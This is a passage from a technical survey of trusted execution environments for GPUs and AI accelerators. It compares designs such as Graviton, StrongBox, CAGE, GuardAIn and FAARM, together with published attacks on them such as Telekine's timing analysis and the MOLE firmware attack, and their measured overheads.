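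The partitions also depend on new code that runs at a high privilege level. In their survey of accelerator TEEs, Wang and colleagues warn that such additions create new ways to attack the rest of the system, and they suggest moving some of Cronus's management code to a lower privilege level.

### Can the untrusted part do harm?

The usual argument for a split is that the code outside the trusted part cannot do harm. This is largely true of Glider because each untrusted library serves only one application. A malicious library can ruin that application's results, but the device kernel keeps it out of other applications' memory. In confidential computing, however, the attacker may control the untrusted part while it handles the victim's commands, as in the minimal split described earlier. AvaGPU avoids this danger by managing protected jobs entirely in the secure world.

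The argument also depends on which harms the designer considers. Clock settings give no direct access to data, which is presumably why *Fortress* leaves them outside the trusted part of the driver. But the frequency attack on the drone applications shows that they can make a GPU miss most of its deadlines, and the earlier fault attacks on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs show that wrong settings can also reveal keys or corrupt results.

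Start-up is a further exception, because AvaGPU leaves device initialisation in the normal world and relies on secure boot to check the initialisation code. Although the main operating system is untrusted once the machine is running, some normal-world code has to be correct when the machine starts.

Even a careful designer may not know everything a GPU's controls can do. The original Radeon driver rejects programs that try to access certain high-numbered registers. Glider's designers found no such registers in AMD's documentation, concluded that the check had nothing to do with security, and left it out of the trusted part. They were probably right, but only AMD could confirm that those register numbers have no effect on isolation. Restoring the check would have added a few thousand lines to the trusted code.

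## Distrusting the driver and letting the GPU enforce isolation

A manufacturer that can change the GPU can assume that an attacker controls the entire driver and have the GPU check the requests that affect security. The driver then does not have to be divided into trusted and untrusted parts. These checks are hard to bypass because every page mapping and command has to reach the GPU, whatever software on the host has done beforehand.

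Graviton was the first full design of this kind, and Wang and colleagues treat it as the start of the formal study of accelerator TEEs. Graviton changes the GPU's command processor and PCIe control logic but leaves the computing cores, memory controller and address translation hardware unchanged.

### Creating a secure context

Graviton protects a secure context, which is a set of GPU resources (device memory, command queues and registers) tied to a cryptographic key pair. The application's runtime holds the private key inside an SGX enclave.

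The GPU first needs a way to prove its identity, so its manufacturer burns a secret endorsement key into the chip. At each start-up, the GPU creates a new attestation key and signs the public half with the endorsement key. The driver sends the signed key to a certificate authority, which checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and issues a certificate. The driver can safely store this certificate because the private half of the attestation key never leaves the command processor.

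The GPU then creates the context as follows:

1. The runtime gives the driver its public key. The driver forwards it to the command processor, with the address where it wants to put the channel's page directory (the top level of the page tables).
2. The command processor checks that the chosen pages are free and in protected memory. It then clears the directory.
3. It generates a channel key and encrypts this with the runtime's public key.
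4. It signs a quote that contains the encrypted channel key, a hash of the public key, the firmware version, and whether debugging is on.
5. The driver delivers the quote and the certificate. The runtime verifies both, compares the hash with its own public key, and decrypts the channel key.

A malicious driver could try to learn the channel key by replacing the runtime's public key with its own in the first step. The hash in the quote defeats this attack, because the substitution would make the hash wrong.

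### Recording who owns each page

Graviton divides device memory into three regions. The driver can read and write the unprotected region, which holds buffers for interrupts and synchronisation. In the protected region, the driver can decide where data goes but cannot access it. Only the command processor can use the hidden region, where it keeps the channel keys and a table of page owners.

The driver still chooses the virtual and physical address of every object, but it must send a request to the command processor to change a page table. It cannot use the application's channel for this because it does not have the key, so Graviton gives it separate "bootstrap" channels. The command processor accepts only memory management commands on these channels and blocks their access to the copy and compute engines.

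The ownership table has one entry for each 4 KB page. Volos and colleagues calculate that it takes up 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory, or about 0.2%. In simplified form, the check for a page in protected memory works like this:

```
map(page, channel):
    if page.state == FREE:
        page.owner = channel
        page.state = MAPPED
        if channel is secure: page.locked = true
    else if key_hash(page.owner) != key_hash(channel):
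        reject
    page.users += 1
    write page table entry; flush old translations
    return authenticated summary of the mapping

unmap(page, channel, authorisation):
    if page.locked and authorisation is invalid:
        reject
    remove page table entry; page.users -= 1
    if page.users == 0: page.state = FREE
```

The earlier attempt to alias page 1,100 fails when Graviton compares the key hashes. It compares keys rather than channels because one application may need several channels that share memory, for example to copy data while a GPU kernel runs.

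Without the check in `unmap`, the driver could release a victim's page and then map it for another program as a free page. The runtime authorises each release with a code that covers the channel, the address, the size and a counter's current value, so the driver cannot forge an authorisation or reuse an old one.

The driver might also place secret data in the unprotected region. The command processor allows such mappings because some buffers belong there. The summary it returns therefore includes the number of protected pages, and the runtime checks this number before it writes anything.

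Before freeing memory, the runtime runs a small GPU kernel to overwrite it. If the application has crashed, the command processor clears the pages instead. One drawback is that the driver can no longer move data to join up small gaps in memory. Volos and colleagues leave a hardware solution to future work.

### Copying data and launching GPU kernels

The copy engine in Graviton has no decryption hardware, so a GPU kernel decrypts the user's data. The runtime has no secure way to copy this first kernel onto the GPU, so it sends the code unencrypted, since the code is not secret. It then has the command processor compute a digest of the pages that contain the code. If the digest matches one computed in the enclave, nobody has altered the code.

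Each later transfer takes four steps:

1. The runtime encrypts the data in the enclave with a new key and writes the ciphertext to ordinary main memory.
2. It sends the GPU an encrypted command to copy the ciphertext into protected device memory.
3. It launches the decryption kernel with another encrypted command, which contains the data's address, the key and the expected authentication tag.
4. The decryption kernel computes the tag itself. If the two tags match, it decrypts the data in place.

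The application's own GPU kernels reach the GPU in the same way. The runtime encrypts every launch command with the channel key, so the driver cannot change the code address or the parameters.

### What Graviton costs

Volos and colleagues could not reprogram a commercial GPU's command processor, so they emulated Graviton's new commands on two NVIDIA cards, using the open-source driver nouveau and runtime gdev. They replaced each new command with a series of existing commands that triggered interrupts, and software on the host then carried out the checks. The prototype also ran outside SGX. The experiments therefore estimate Graviton's speed but do not test whether real hardware would resist an attack.

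Training an image-recognition network on the CIFAR-10 dataset took 17% longer, pricing financial options 26% longer, and training a network on handwritten digits 33% longer. The 17% figure assumes a hardware decryption engine in the command processor, which the experiment simulated with a short delay. With decryption in software, the training phase for CIFAR-10 was 53% slower. That network launches many short GPU kernels, and each secure launch added 9.2 microseconds.

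Encryption and decryption caused most of the overhead. Copying 64 MB took 177 ms instead of 11 ms, partly because the CPU had no special instructions for the hash function and the GPU had none for the cipher. The options program runs one long GPU kernel per batch, so checking encrypted commands hardly slowed it. Its isolation overhead came mainly from creating the context and loading the code. Creating a context took 253 ms instead of 78 ms.

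### What the driver can learn from timing

Graviton's driver still decides when to submit a command, which program goes first and whether a program runs at all. It can prevent the creation of secure contexts by setting the protected region too small. It also observes when each GPU kernel finishes, which can reveal something about the data.

Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) used this information in *Telekine* to classify images they could not see. They ran ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, on pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Each layer of the network corresponds roughly to one GPU kernel, and the kernel's running time depends slightly on the features in the image. The researchers trained a second model to predict the image's class from these times alone.

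| Possible classes | Accuracy from timing | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 4 | 42% | 25% |

With 30 classes, the attack was still more than 1.9 times as accurate as guessing. It worked better on batches, reaching 65.4% accuracy when all 32 images in a batch came from one of four classes. An attacker can thus narrow down what an image shows, but this is far from identifying one class among 1,000.

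The likely cause is that the GPU handles multiplication by zero differently. When the researchers set all the network's weights to zero, the timing model did little better than chance. They used an AMD GPU, and preliminary tests suggested the attack is much weaker on NVIDIA hardware. The network's total running time revealed almost nothing, so a defence mainly has to hide the times of individual GPU kernels.

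#### Sending commands at a fixed rate

Telekine runs the application and the GPU runtime on the user's computer. An untrusted relay in the cloud forwards encrypted commands to a GPU with protection like Graviton's. Telekine does not put the application in a cloud CPU's TEE because Intel's and Arm's TEEs do not protect against side channels.

The software on the user's computer reduces every GPU operation to a data copy or a kernel launch and sends these on a fixed schedule. For example, it might launch 16 kernels every 3 ms and transfer 4 MB in each direction every 6 ms. It splits large copies, pads small ones, and fills empty slots with dummy copies and launches, so an observer sees the same pattern whatever the data.

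A copy normally waits for earlier GPU kernels to finish, which would disrupt this pattern. Telekine therefore puts copies and the application's kernels in separate command queues. A kernel that needs new data waits on the GPU until a tag in a buffer shows that the data has arrived. If the user's computer requests a result too early, it receives an old tag and repeats the copy in a later slot.

The GPU also needs features that Graviton lacks. It has to hide the interrupts that signal when a GPU kernel finishes, accept dummy launches, and take commands from the queue at a rate that does not depend on how long the current GPU kernel runs. It must not run two tenants' programs at once if they could observe each other through shared hardware.

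Compared with an unprotected GPU attached directly to the user's computer, Telekine slowed the training of image-recognition networks by 10–22% and programs that analyse graphs by 18–41%. Inference between Austin and a data centre in Dallas was up to 8% slower with batches of 64 images. The example schedule's constant traffic would use about 5.3 gigabits per second in each direction, even when there is nothing to send. The schedule can also reveal the type of job, since machine learning and graph analysis use different schedules.

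### ITX: fixing the whole job in advance

In Graviton, trusted software on the CPU still directs the job one command at a time. Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore removed this dependence with ITX, a set of extensions to Graphcore's machine learning accelerator, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, which appeared at the USENIX ATC conference in 2023.

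The IPU suits this approach because the compiler decides almost everything before the job starts, leaving the host very little to decide. The chip has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory. The compiler assigns work to the cores and schedules every transfer between them and to the host, so the compiled program contains the job's entire order of execution.

A model's developer compiles the program on a secure computer and encrypts it. Data providers encrypt their data separately, and everyone uploads their encrypted files to an untrusted server. A security chip on the IPU's board then switches the IPU to a trusted mode, in which the host cannot access the IPU's memory or settings. Only a reset that clears the memory can end this mode. The security chip sends each party a signed report about the device and the job. Once satisfied, the parties release their keys to the chip and can go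 offline while the IPU trains the model.

Hardware on the IPU decrypts data as it arrives, in blocks of up to 1 KB. Each block has a unique number. The program can check whether that number is the one that should come next, and so reject a block that the host has repeated or moved.

Users have to trust the IPU, the security chip, the board's control unit and the compiler, but not the host's CPU, driver or runtime. Parties who distrust one another can each compile the program and check that they get the same result. Vaswani and colleagues report that ITX added less than 5% overhead when training standard neural networks on a development board, and that its extensions use less than 1% of the chip. Training on the IPU was also up to 17 times faster than confidential training on AMD CPUs. Unlike Graviton, ITX existed in silicon, although it was experimental. The security chip was separate from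 the IPU and the links between IPUs were unencrypted, so an attacker with physical access could have targeted those connections.

### GuardAIn: locking memory before decryption

ITX requires programs compiled in advance, which does not fit well with the interactive way people use language models. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues make this criticism in *GUARDAIN*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, and propose a design that works with ordinary PyTorch programs. The design runs on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU), and changes the device's firmware rather than its hardware.

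The user trusts only the NPU and its firmware. The model's owner and the data's owner each agree on a separate key with the NPU, and the untrusted driver loads the encrypted model and data as usual. When the host tells the NPU to start, the firmware performs these steps:

1. It removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the data and the intermediate results.
2. It checks the job and decrypts the model and data.
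3. It runs the model and encrypts the result with the data owner's key.
4. It gives the host access to the encrypted result.

The first step must finish before decryption begins, or the host could read the plaintext. If the host interrupts the NPU at this point, the signal that starts decryption never arrives. A malicious host might also give the model's address as the output address, so that the NPU would later release the model as if it were a result. To prevent this, the firmware records which addresses are in use and rejects overlapping ones.

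With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, GuardAIn slowed an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 0.028% and a much smaller GPT-Neo model by 0.91%. Training a small language model took 0.16% longer. The overhead is low because the NPU decrypts the model only once. After that, it only decrypts the inputs and encrypts the outputs, which are small compared with the amount of computation.

GuardAIn serves one tenant at a time and leaves side-channel attacks out of scope. The host can also see the model's layer structure, because the unmodified AI software needs it to prepare the job. The model's owner can disguise the names of the layers but not their arrangement.

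### Does protecting each command protect the whole task?

Wang and colleagues object that Graviton protects individual commands but not their sequence, so a malicious host could insert, change or reorder tasks. Graviton's protocol does not support this claim as they state it.

Suppose an application sends three commands through one channel: number 41 applies a ReLU function, number 42 multiplies two matrices and number 43 applies a softmax function. If the driver delivers the softmax in place of the multiplication, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the number 42 and the authentication check fails. The same happens if the driver omits the multiplication or repeats the ReLU. The driver cannot insert a command of its own because it lacks the channel key. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) also credits Graviton with verifying a whole group of commands before the group starts and rejecting repeated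 ones.

The claim is stronger for applications that use several channels, because the channels have separate counters and the application must coordinate the channels itself. If the application relies on a completion signal in unprotected memory, a malicious driver could forge the signal and make the next GPU kernel start too early. Volos and colleagues do not discuss this attack.

The channels in one context also share a key, but the description of Graviton does not explain how their counters avoid producing the same nonce. Reusing a nonce with the same key would undermine AES-GCM. An implementation could prevent this by including the channel's identifier in the nonce. Without the identifier, the driver might be able to deliver a command to the wrong channel.

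The counter also doesn't show the model's owner and the data's owner that the trusted runtime sent the sequence they had agreed on. To verify this, they would have to attest the application in the CPU's TEE. GuardAIn has no CPU TEE, so its untrusted host writes the task list, and the NPU has to check the order.

#### How GuardAIn checks the sequence

GuardAIn treats a model as a list of operators, such as a matrix multiplication. It uses message authentication codes (MACs), short values that only someone with the right key can compute. For a job with three operators, the protocol works as follows:

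1. The model's owner encrypts the code of each operator and computes a MAC for it. The owner then computes one more MAC over the three MACs in order and sends this sequence code to the data's owner.
2. The host loads the operators into the NPU and sends the data's owner a list of their addresses in the order of execution.
3. The data's owner uses its own key to compute one MAC over the address list and another over the sequence code.
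4. When the job starts, the NPU locks the memory, reads the addresses from the actual task list and checks them against the first MAC.
5. It then decrypts the operators in that order, checks each one, recomputes the sequence code and compares the result with the second MAC. It decrypts the model's weights only if everything matches.

If the host swaps two tasks after the data's owner has approved the addresses, the fourth step fails. If the host instead sends the owner a list that is already in the wrong order, the fourth step succeeds but the fifth fails because the operators produce a different sequence code. Adding a task also causes a failure because it changes the address list. These checks cover the operators' code and order, while the memory rules described earlier control where results can go.

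### WADJET: releasing only complete jobs

Wang and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to systems that check pieces smaller than a Graviton command. WADJET deals with accelerators built on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be reconfigured. The driver starts a job by writing a series of values to the accelerator's registers. El-Hadedy assumes the driver and the operating system may be hostile.

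A matrix multiplication in this system takes 12 register writes, which set the addresses, matrix sizes and control settings and then start the accelerator. El-Hadedy simulated an attacker who combined the first writes of one approved job with the remaining writes of another. When the system authenticated each write separately, it accepted all the writes in 11,000 attempts, and in 8,000 of them the accelerator started with settings that nobody had approved. Adding a counter that allowed gaps did not help. A strictly consecutive counter kept the accelerator from starting, but some of the wrong values had already reached the registers.

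WADJET puts a gate in the FPGA's circuits, and the processor can reach the accelerator's registers only through this gate. A separate trusted computer encrypts the complete list of register writes for a job, together with a sequence number. The gate verifies the whole list, marks the number as used, and only then writes the registers itself.

In hardware tests with a small language model, El-Hadedy sent 21,000 approved jobs through the gate, and every one reached the accelerator. The gate rejected all 14,700 attempts to submit an altered or repeated job. Its checks added about 10 microseconds to the start of each job. The tests did not include mixed jobs, because all approved jobs on a board used the same three addresses and could differ only in matrix size.

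WADJET is less strict than Graviton in one respect. Its gate accepts any number higher than the last, so a driver can skip a job and continue with the next. El-Hadedy treats this as denial of service, but skipping one layer of a neural network could also change the answer. WADJET does not protect each job's inputs and weights, which the untrusted software places in memory, so it would need to work alongside a system that does. Users must also trust the software that loads the gate's key at start-up, and the platform must prevent the driver from resetting or reconfiguring the FPGA.

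### SAGE: attestation without hardware support

All the designs so far need new hardware, new firmware or reconfigurable circuits. In *SAGE* (2022), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues tried to establish trust in an unmodified NVIDIA A100, which has no confidential mode. Their method relies on timing rather than on a secret key in the chip.

A verifier in an SGX enclave sends the GPU a small program and a random challenge. The program computes a checksum over its own code, starting from the challenge. The verifier computes the same checksum and measures how long the GPU takes. If an attacker has altered the program, either the checksum should be wrong or the extra work needed to fake it should cause a noticeable delay.

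This works only if the genuine program leaves no spare capacity. SAGE therefore runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors and gives each thread 32 registers, which uses all 65,536 registers on each multiprocessor. An attacker who needs another register has to use slower memory, with a delay of about 30 clock cycles instead of four. The program also reads its own code in an unpredictable order and changes some of its instructions according to the current checksum, which makes it hard to run an altered copy while checking a clean one.

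Once the GPU has answered correctly and on time, it and the verifier agree on a secret key. The GPU program then hashes the user's GPU kernel and the verifier checks the hash, after which the two sides can exchange encrypted data.

The verifier must know the exact GPU model and its clock speed, because a faster GPU, or perhaps an unexpectedly high clock speed, could give an attacker enough time to fake the answer. Ivanov and colleagues found it very difficult to control the A100's instructions precisely without NVIDIA's help. They assume that NVIDIA could add an instruction to clear the GPU's instruction cache, which would make the timing easier to control.

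SAGE does not fully remove the driver from the TCB. Ivanov and colleagues assume the attacker controls the operating system, but they list the GPU driver and runtime among the trusted components and suggest moving them into SGX later. The timed checksum shows which program was running during the test, but the driver still controls the page tables and could presumably map the user's data into another program's memory afterwards.

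## Distrusting the driver behind a CPU-side shim

A designer who cannot change the GPU can still distrust the driver by putting the checks on the CPU. StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE do this for Arm devices such as phones, where the CPU and GPU usually share main memory. Sharing memory allows a compromised operating system to read the GPU's data directly, but it also means that the CPU's memory protection covers everything the GPU works on. A shim can use that protection to block the driver from accessing a job's memory while the data is in plaintext.

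In *StrongBox*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from the observation that a driver can allocate memory and schedule jobs without access to the data. They rejected three alternatives. Moving the driver and runtime into the TEE, or sharing a virtual GPU through a hypervisor, would have added a lot of trusted code, and new protection hardware inside the GPU would have excluded existing devices.

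### One job behind a shim

Suppose a phone app uses a neural network to recognise a face in a private photo. With a shim, the job runs as follows:

1. The driver reserves memory, builds the GPU's page tables, and loads the GPU kernels together with the encrypted photo and weights.
2. When the job is ready, the driver calls the security monitor instead of starting the GPU.
3. The monitor closes the GPU's registers and the job's memory to the driver, then checks the page tables and registers.
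4. It decrypts the data and verifies that nobody has altered the data or the code.
5. It starts the GPU, which computes on the plaintext.
6. When the GPU has finished, the monitor encrypts the result, erases the remaining plaintext and reopens the memory.

As in GuardAIn, the monitor must close the memory to the driver before decryption. It must also do this before checking anything, or the driver could change a page table entry just after the check. If the driver starts the GPU without calling the monitor, it gains nothing, because the GPU computes on ciphertext.

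### StrongBox

Like AvaGPU, StrongBox uses Arm TrustZone. Its shim runs in the secure monitor, which switches the processor between the normal and secure worlds and is more privileged than the operating system in either.

StrongBox uses two hardware mechanisms to restrict access to memory. Stage-2 translation, which AvaGPU also uses, controls which pages software on the CPU can access. The TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC) controls what the GPU and other devices can access, but it supports only eight memory regions. StrongBox needs both because a job's buffers are scattered over too many places for eight regions to cover, and the CPU's stage-2 tables do not restrict devices that use DMA. StrongBox therefore keeps confidential jobs in one region of 256 MB and their page tables in another of 8 MB. The TZASC protects these regions from devices, while stage-2 translation opens and closes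 individual pages to the operating system.

After the driver hands over a job, the monitor removes the GPU's registers from the operating system's memory map. It then makes these checks:

- **Hidden jobs.** The GPU's status registers must show that nothing else is running.
- **Page tables.** The GPU must be using the expected tables, and these must not map a page twice or map private data to unprotected memory.
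- **Code and data.** Both must match authentication codes computed with the user's key.

If the checks succeed, the monitor directs the GPU's completion interrupt to itself and writes the start command. It then returns the CPU to the operating system, which can run other programs while the GPU computes.

A job often consists of several tasks that run one after another. The table shows who can access its memory at each stage.

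| Stage and memory | Operating system and driver | GPU | Other devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation: code and encrypted data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task running: its code and decrypted data | No | Yes | No |
| Between tasks: plaintext that a later task needs | No | No | No |
| Between tasks: everything else | Yes | No | No |
| After the last task: encrypted result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The GPU loses access between tasks because the driver could otherwise submit a malicious task that reads the remaining plaintext. The driver can read the page tables throughout the job, but the monitor intercepts and checks every attempt to change them.

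StrongBox decrypts a buffer before its first use and encrypts or erases it after its last. Keeping the buffer in plaintext between tasks avoids a great deal of encryption. One test program, which factorises a matrix, runs 382 tasks on a single 16 MB buffer. Encrypting the buffer after every task would mean processing about 6 GB of data, and decrypting it again each time would double the work.

#### Fitting the shim to a closed GPU

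Stage-2 translation works on whole pages, so two buffers must never share a page, because reopening it for one would expose the other. Arm's closed-source runtime sometimes puts two buffers on the same page. To prevent this, StrongBox requests an extra page for each buffer and moves the buffer's start to the next page boundary, and the monitor checks the result.

To verify a GPU kernel, the monitor also has to find where the kernel begins and ends, but the GPU's job description doesn't directly specify either point. Deng, Wang and their colleagues found the start by reverse engineering and worked out the length from an unofficial description of the GPU's instructions. A new GPU generation might require this work again.

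In StrongBox, the authentication code for each task covers both the task's code and its position in the job, so the check fails if the driver swaps two tasks. The objection about task order that the survey of accelerator TEEs raises against Graviton therefore does not apply to StrongBox.

#### Trusted code and speed

The original version added 1,366 lines of trusted code, while the Mali driver, which it leaves untrusted, has about 30,000. It still trusted everything in the secure world, including its operating system. Wang, Deng and colleagues removed this assumption in *Building a Lightweight Trusted Execution Environment for Arm GPUs*. They point out that OP-TEE, a widely used secure operating system, had grown from 60,000 lines to 300,000 and that attackers had found flaws in such systems.

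The revised design applies stage-2 translation to the secure world too, which processors can do from version 8.4 of Arm's architecture. This raised the total to 1,871 lines, including 179 lines of changes to the driver, which users do not have to trust. No development board supported the new feature, so the researchers tested it in Arm's simulator. Using the equivalent feature in the normal world, they estimated an average slowdown of less than 0.2%.

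The main performance tests used an Arm Juno R2 development board with a Mali-T624 GPU. StrongBox slowed six standard GPU programs by 4.70% to 15.26%. A program that solves systems of equations took 51.8 seconds instead of 49.4, and a matrix factorisation program took 4.5 seconds instead of 3.9. Ordinary CPU programs ran 1.91% slower alongside a confidential GPU job and 1.28% slower alongside a normal one.

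StrongBox runs only one confidential application at a time, and others must wait until all of that application's tasks finish. Its threat model excludes denial of service, side channels and physical attacks.

### CAGE: an empty job for the driver

StrongBox suits phones without a hypervisor. On a server, the hypervisor normally controls stage-2 translation, so an attacker who compromised it could remove StrongBox's protection. *CAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) presents a shim for Arm CCA that avoids this problem.

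CCA adds two worlds to TrustZone's two. The realm world contains the CVMs, which Arm calls realms, and the root world contains the monitor. A granule protection table, which only the monitor can change, assigns each block of memory to one of the four worlds, and the hardware checks it at every access. Software in the normal world can reach only normal memory.

CCA originally treated the GPU as a device of the normal world, which cannot read a realm's memory. Arm had proposed an extension to let realms use devices securely, but complete hardware did not yet exist. ACAI's answer was to place the whole driver in the realm. CAGE leaves the driver outside and gives it an empty copy of the job to manage:

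1. The user sends the private data to the realm through an encrypted channel, with authentication codes for the job's code, buffer descriptions and position in the sequence.
2. The driver receives only the code and the buffer descriptions, such as how large each buffer must be. It builds a "stub" task with page tables and buffers that contain no private data.
3. The monitor closes the GPU's registers, the code and the task's metadata to the driver. It verifies the authentication codes and checks that the GPU is idle.
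4. The monitor creates the real task in the realm, with its own buffers and page tables. It checks the driver's mappings for duplicates and forbidden addresses before copying them.
5. It points the GPU to the real buffers and tables, then starts the task. The results stay in the realm.

Each device can have its own granule protection table, and CAGE uses this to give the GPU access to the realm. The GPU's table labels the realm's memory as normal, along with the task's code and metadata, and labels all other memory as root. The GPU can therefore read the current job but no other realm's data. The tables for the CPU and other devices block them from accessing the job.

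The driver can still interfere, but with little effect. If it sends the stub task straight to the GPU, the GPU receives no private data. If it submits tasks in the wrong order or changes a buffer description, the authentication code does not match. False metadata can make the job fail, which CAGE treats as denial of service.

CAGE reserves the GPU for a single task rather than a whole application, so several realms and ordinary programs can take turns using it more often. CAGE also no longer has to decrypt data before a GPU job or encrypt the result afterwards, since the realm stores both as plaintext in protected memory.

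#### What CAGE adds and what it measured

A line count for a shim usually covers only the code its designers added. CAGE adds 1,301 lines to the monitor, about half of them for managing stub and real tasks. But the existing monitor has about 400,000 lines, according to Wang and colleagues, and CAGE also relies on between 2,000 and 26,000 lines of software that isolates realms on the CPU.

No hardware with the necessary CCA features was available, so the researchers built two prototypes. One ran in Arm's simulator, with a test device in place of the GPU, and showed that the access controls worked. The other ran on the same type of board as StrongBox and replaced CCA's instructions with older ones that take about as long.

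The second prototype slowed the same six programs by 0.58% to 5.31%, or 2.45% on average. In the equation solver, managing and protecting 4,094 tasks took about 0.4 seconds, or 0.1 milliseconds per task. StrongBox's published times imply an average slowdown of about 11%, but the comparison favours CAGE because timing in the CAGE tests began after the data had reached the realm, which leaves out the time spent decrypting it.

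### MyTEE: protection without TrustZone's memory controls

Some cheap devices lack the hardware that StrongBox requires. The chip in the Raspberry Pi 3 can switch into TrustZone's secure state but has no TZASC. It also has no IOMMU, so any peripheral that uses DMA could read the secure world's memory. *MyTEE* (Han and Jang, 2023) builds a TEE on this chip using page tables and a filter for DMA requests.

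A small hypervisor uses stage-2 translation to hide the TEE from the operating system. The monitor checks every change to the page tables that the operating system and the hypervisor share, so even a compromised hypervisor cannot add a mapping to the TEE.

Page tables on the CPU do not limit DMA. The chip's main DMA controller follows a chain of instruction blocks in memory, each with a source, a destination and a size. When the operating system tries to start a transfer, the hypervisor copies the whole chain into protected memory and checks every address. It then gives the controller the copy, so the operating system cannot change the instructions after the check.

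MyTEE differs most from StrongBox and CAGE in how the driver operates a protected device. It temporarily gives short pieces of driver code the hypervisor's privilege. For example, to send a command to a security chip, the driver prepares the message as usual. After a check that the write goes to a permitted address, the few lines that write the message to the chip's protected registers run with the higher privilege. MyTEE records the command in a protected log, and the application in the TEE rejects the chip's response if the log does not match its request.

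This makes the driver partially trusted rather than untrusted, because the privileged lines of code do part of the driver's work. A flaw in them could let an attacker falsify the log but would not expose the TEE, since the page tables stay read-only and the hypervisor monitors writes to the DMA controller.

Han and Jang demonstrated MyTEE with the security chip, a display buffer and a USB keyboard. In the keyboard example, the Num Lock light shows the user that the TEE is receiving the keystrokes, and the hypervisor prevents the operating system from turning the light on at other times. None of the examples runs a computation on a GPU, so they provide little evidence about the overhead of protecting a neural network.

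Users of MyTEE have to trust the hypervisor, the additions to the monitor and the privileged lines of code in each driver. The slowdown for the system as a whole was negligible. The slowdown for the three devices depended on the type of device and how long an operation normally took.

### MOLE: a processor inside the GPU

StrongBox and CAGE treat the GPU as a single piece of trusted hardware. But newer Mali GPUs contain a small processor, the microcontroller unit (MCU), which schedules jobs and allocates resources. The MCU runs firmware that the driver loads when the GPU starts.

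Lu and colleagues, who presented their MOLE attack at the security conference CCS in October 2025, found that the GPU ran an altered version of this MCU firmware without verifying it. The altered firmware could also reach memory that a TEE had closed to the driver.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), which proposes a defence, reports that MOLE can copy protected data at more than 40 MB per second, so copying a 1 GB model would take about 25 seconds. The attack can also change a neural network's answers, for example by making it misclassify an image. It slows the GPU so little that a user would probably not notice.

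#### Why the shims' reasoning failed

A shim is meant to protect private data by ensuring that it is always either encrypted or in memory the driver cannot access. During the MOLE attack, the monitor still blocks the driver from reading the memory directly before decrypting the data there, but malicious firmware reads the plaintext and copies it out for the attacker.

The argument leaves out the GPU, which must have access to the plaintext to compute on it. The MCU is part of the GPU, so it gets the same access. An attacker who controls the driver can load malicious MCU firmware before the job begins, and the firmware can wait until the monitor has decrypted the data. Checking the page tables and the GPU kernels does not detect the malicious code, because it is in neither.

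CAGE's separate table for each realm would probably limit the damage from malicious firmware. If the MCU's memory accesses go through the same hardware check as the rest of the GPU's, the firmware could not read a realm that is not using the GPU. It could still read the current job's data, because the table has to make that data available.

The Mali-T624 in the StrongBox and CAGE prototypes belongs to an older generation, in which the driver manages the job queue through the GPU's registers. Newer Mali GPUs move much of this work from the CPU to firmware, so trusting the GPU means trusting considerably more software than it did in the older generation.

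MOLE does not apply to MyTEE's three demonstrations in the same way, although Lu and colleagues list MyTEE among the shim designs. Han and Jang do make a comparable assumption, that the connected devices are not malicious. Any of those devices that loads its firmware from the operating system would need a similar check.

### When the user relies on an untrusted driver

If nobody verifies the firmware that the driver supplies to the GPU, the driver can expose the user's data by supplying the wrong firmware. On such a GPU, the user relies on the driver behind a shim for availability and also trusts it to supply the right firmware, even if the shim's designers call the driver untrusted.

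That single function brings back most of the code the shim was supposed to exclude. A flaw anywhere in the driver's roughly 30,000 lines, such as those *PhantomMap* exploited, might let an attacker replace the file. The operating system can also replace it.

StrongBox (Deng et al.) explicitly trusts the GPU's firmware, on the grounds that secure boot and remote attestation can guarantee it. Secure boot protects the monitor, which the machine verifies as it starts. But the Mali driver loads the MCU's firmware later, from a file that the operating system controls. Secure boot provides no evidence about that file unless the chain of checks extends to it. A CVM whose measured boot stops before the GPU driver has the same gap.

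CAGE likewise assumes a trustworthy GPU. It adds that CCA's attestation can cover the GPU hardware, but a report that only identifies genuine hardware would not reveal altered firmware.

#### The cost of closing the gap

Lu and colleagues argue that something inside the TEE has to verify the firmware and keep it intact, but they count about 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, compared with about 5,000 for a typical shim. Moving all the firmware-related code into the TEE would make the code there 13 times as large and remove the main advantage of a shim.

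The dilemma is less severe if the monitor only has to check a signature, because a program that verifies a file can be much smaller than the file or the software that uses it. The firmware would still belong to the TCB, since a flaw in it could expose the data. It already belonged there before anyone verified it, but the published line counts left it out.

A signature check needs a trustworthy signer, which is hard to guarantee in Mali's supply chain. Arm gives the firmware to device makers under confidentiality agreements, and they pass it on to developers and users. Outsiders cannot audit the firmware because its source code is closed. Some device makers publish it on GitHub, where an attacker could set up a convincing copy of the official page. A developer might then download malicious firmware by mistake, and an honest driver might load it.

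Not all GPUs have this weakness. On NVIDIA's H100, a security processor verifies the firmware that the driver supplies. Lu and colleagues report that AMD publishes documentation for the comparable processor in its GPUs but does not allow modified firmware.

### FAARM: checking the firmware in the monitor

Hasan proposes to let the driver continue to fetch the firmware while the monitor decides whether to load it. The manufacturer keeps its private signing key offline and stores the matching public key in each device. It distributes the firmware with a manifest, a short file that gives the version and identifies the MCU. When the driver passes this package to the monitor, FAARM performs these steps:

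```
verify_and_lock(firmware, manifest, signature):
    digest = SHA256(firmware)
    if signature is invalid for (digest, manifest): reject
    if manifest.version <= last_accepted_version: reject
    write firmware to the MCU's memory
    lock that memory against changes
    last_accepted_version = manifest.version
```

The signature stops the driver from substituting its own firmware. The version check stops it from installing a genuine old version with a known flaw, and the lock stops it from changing the firmware later. The whole procedure took 1.56 milliseconds on average, including 1.34 milliseconds to check the signature. Hasan compares this with a typical GPU start-up time of more than 100 milliseconds.

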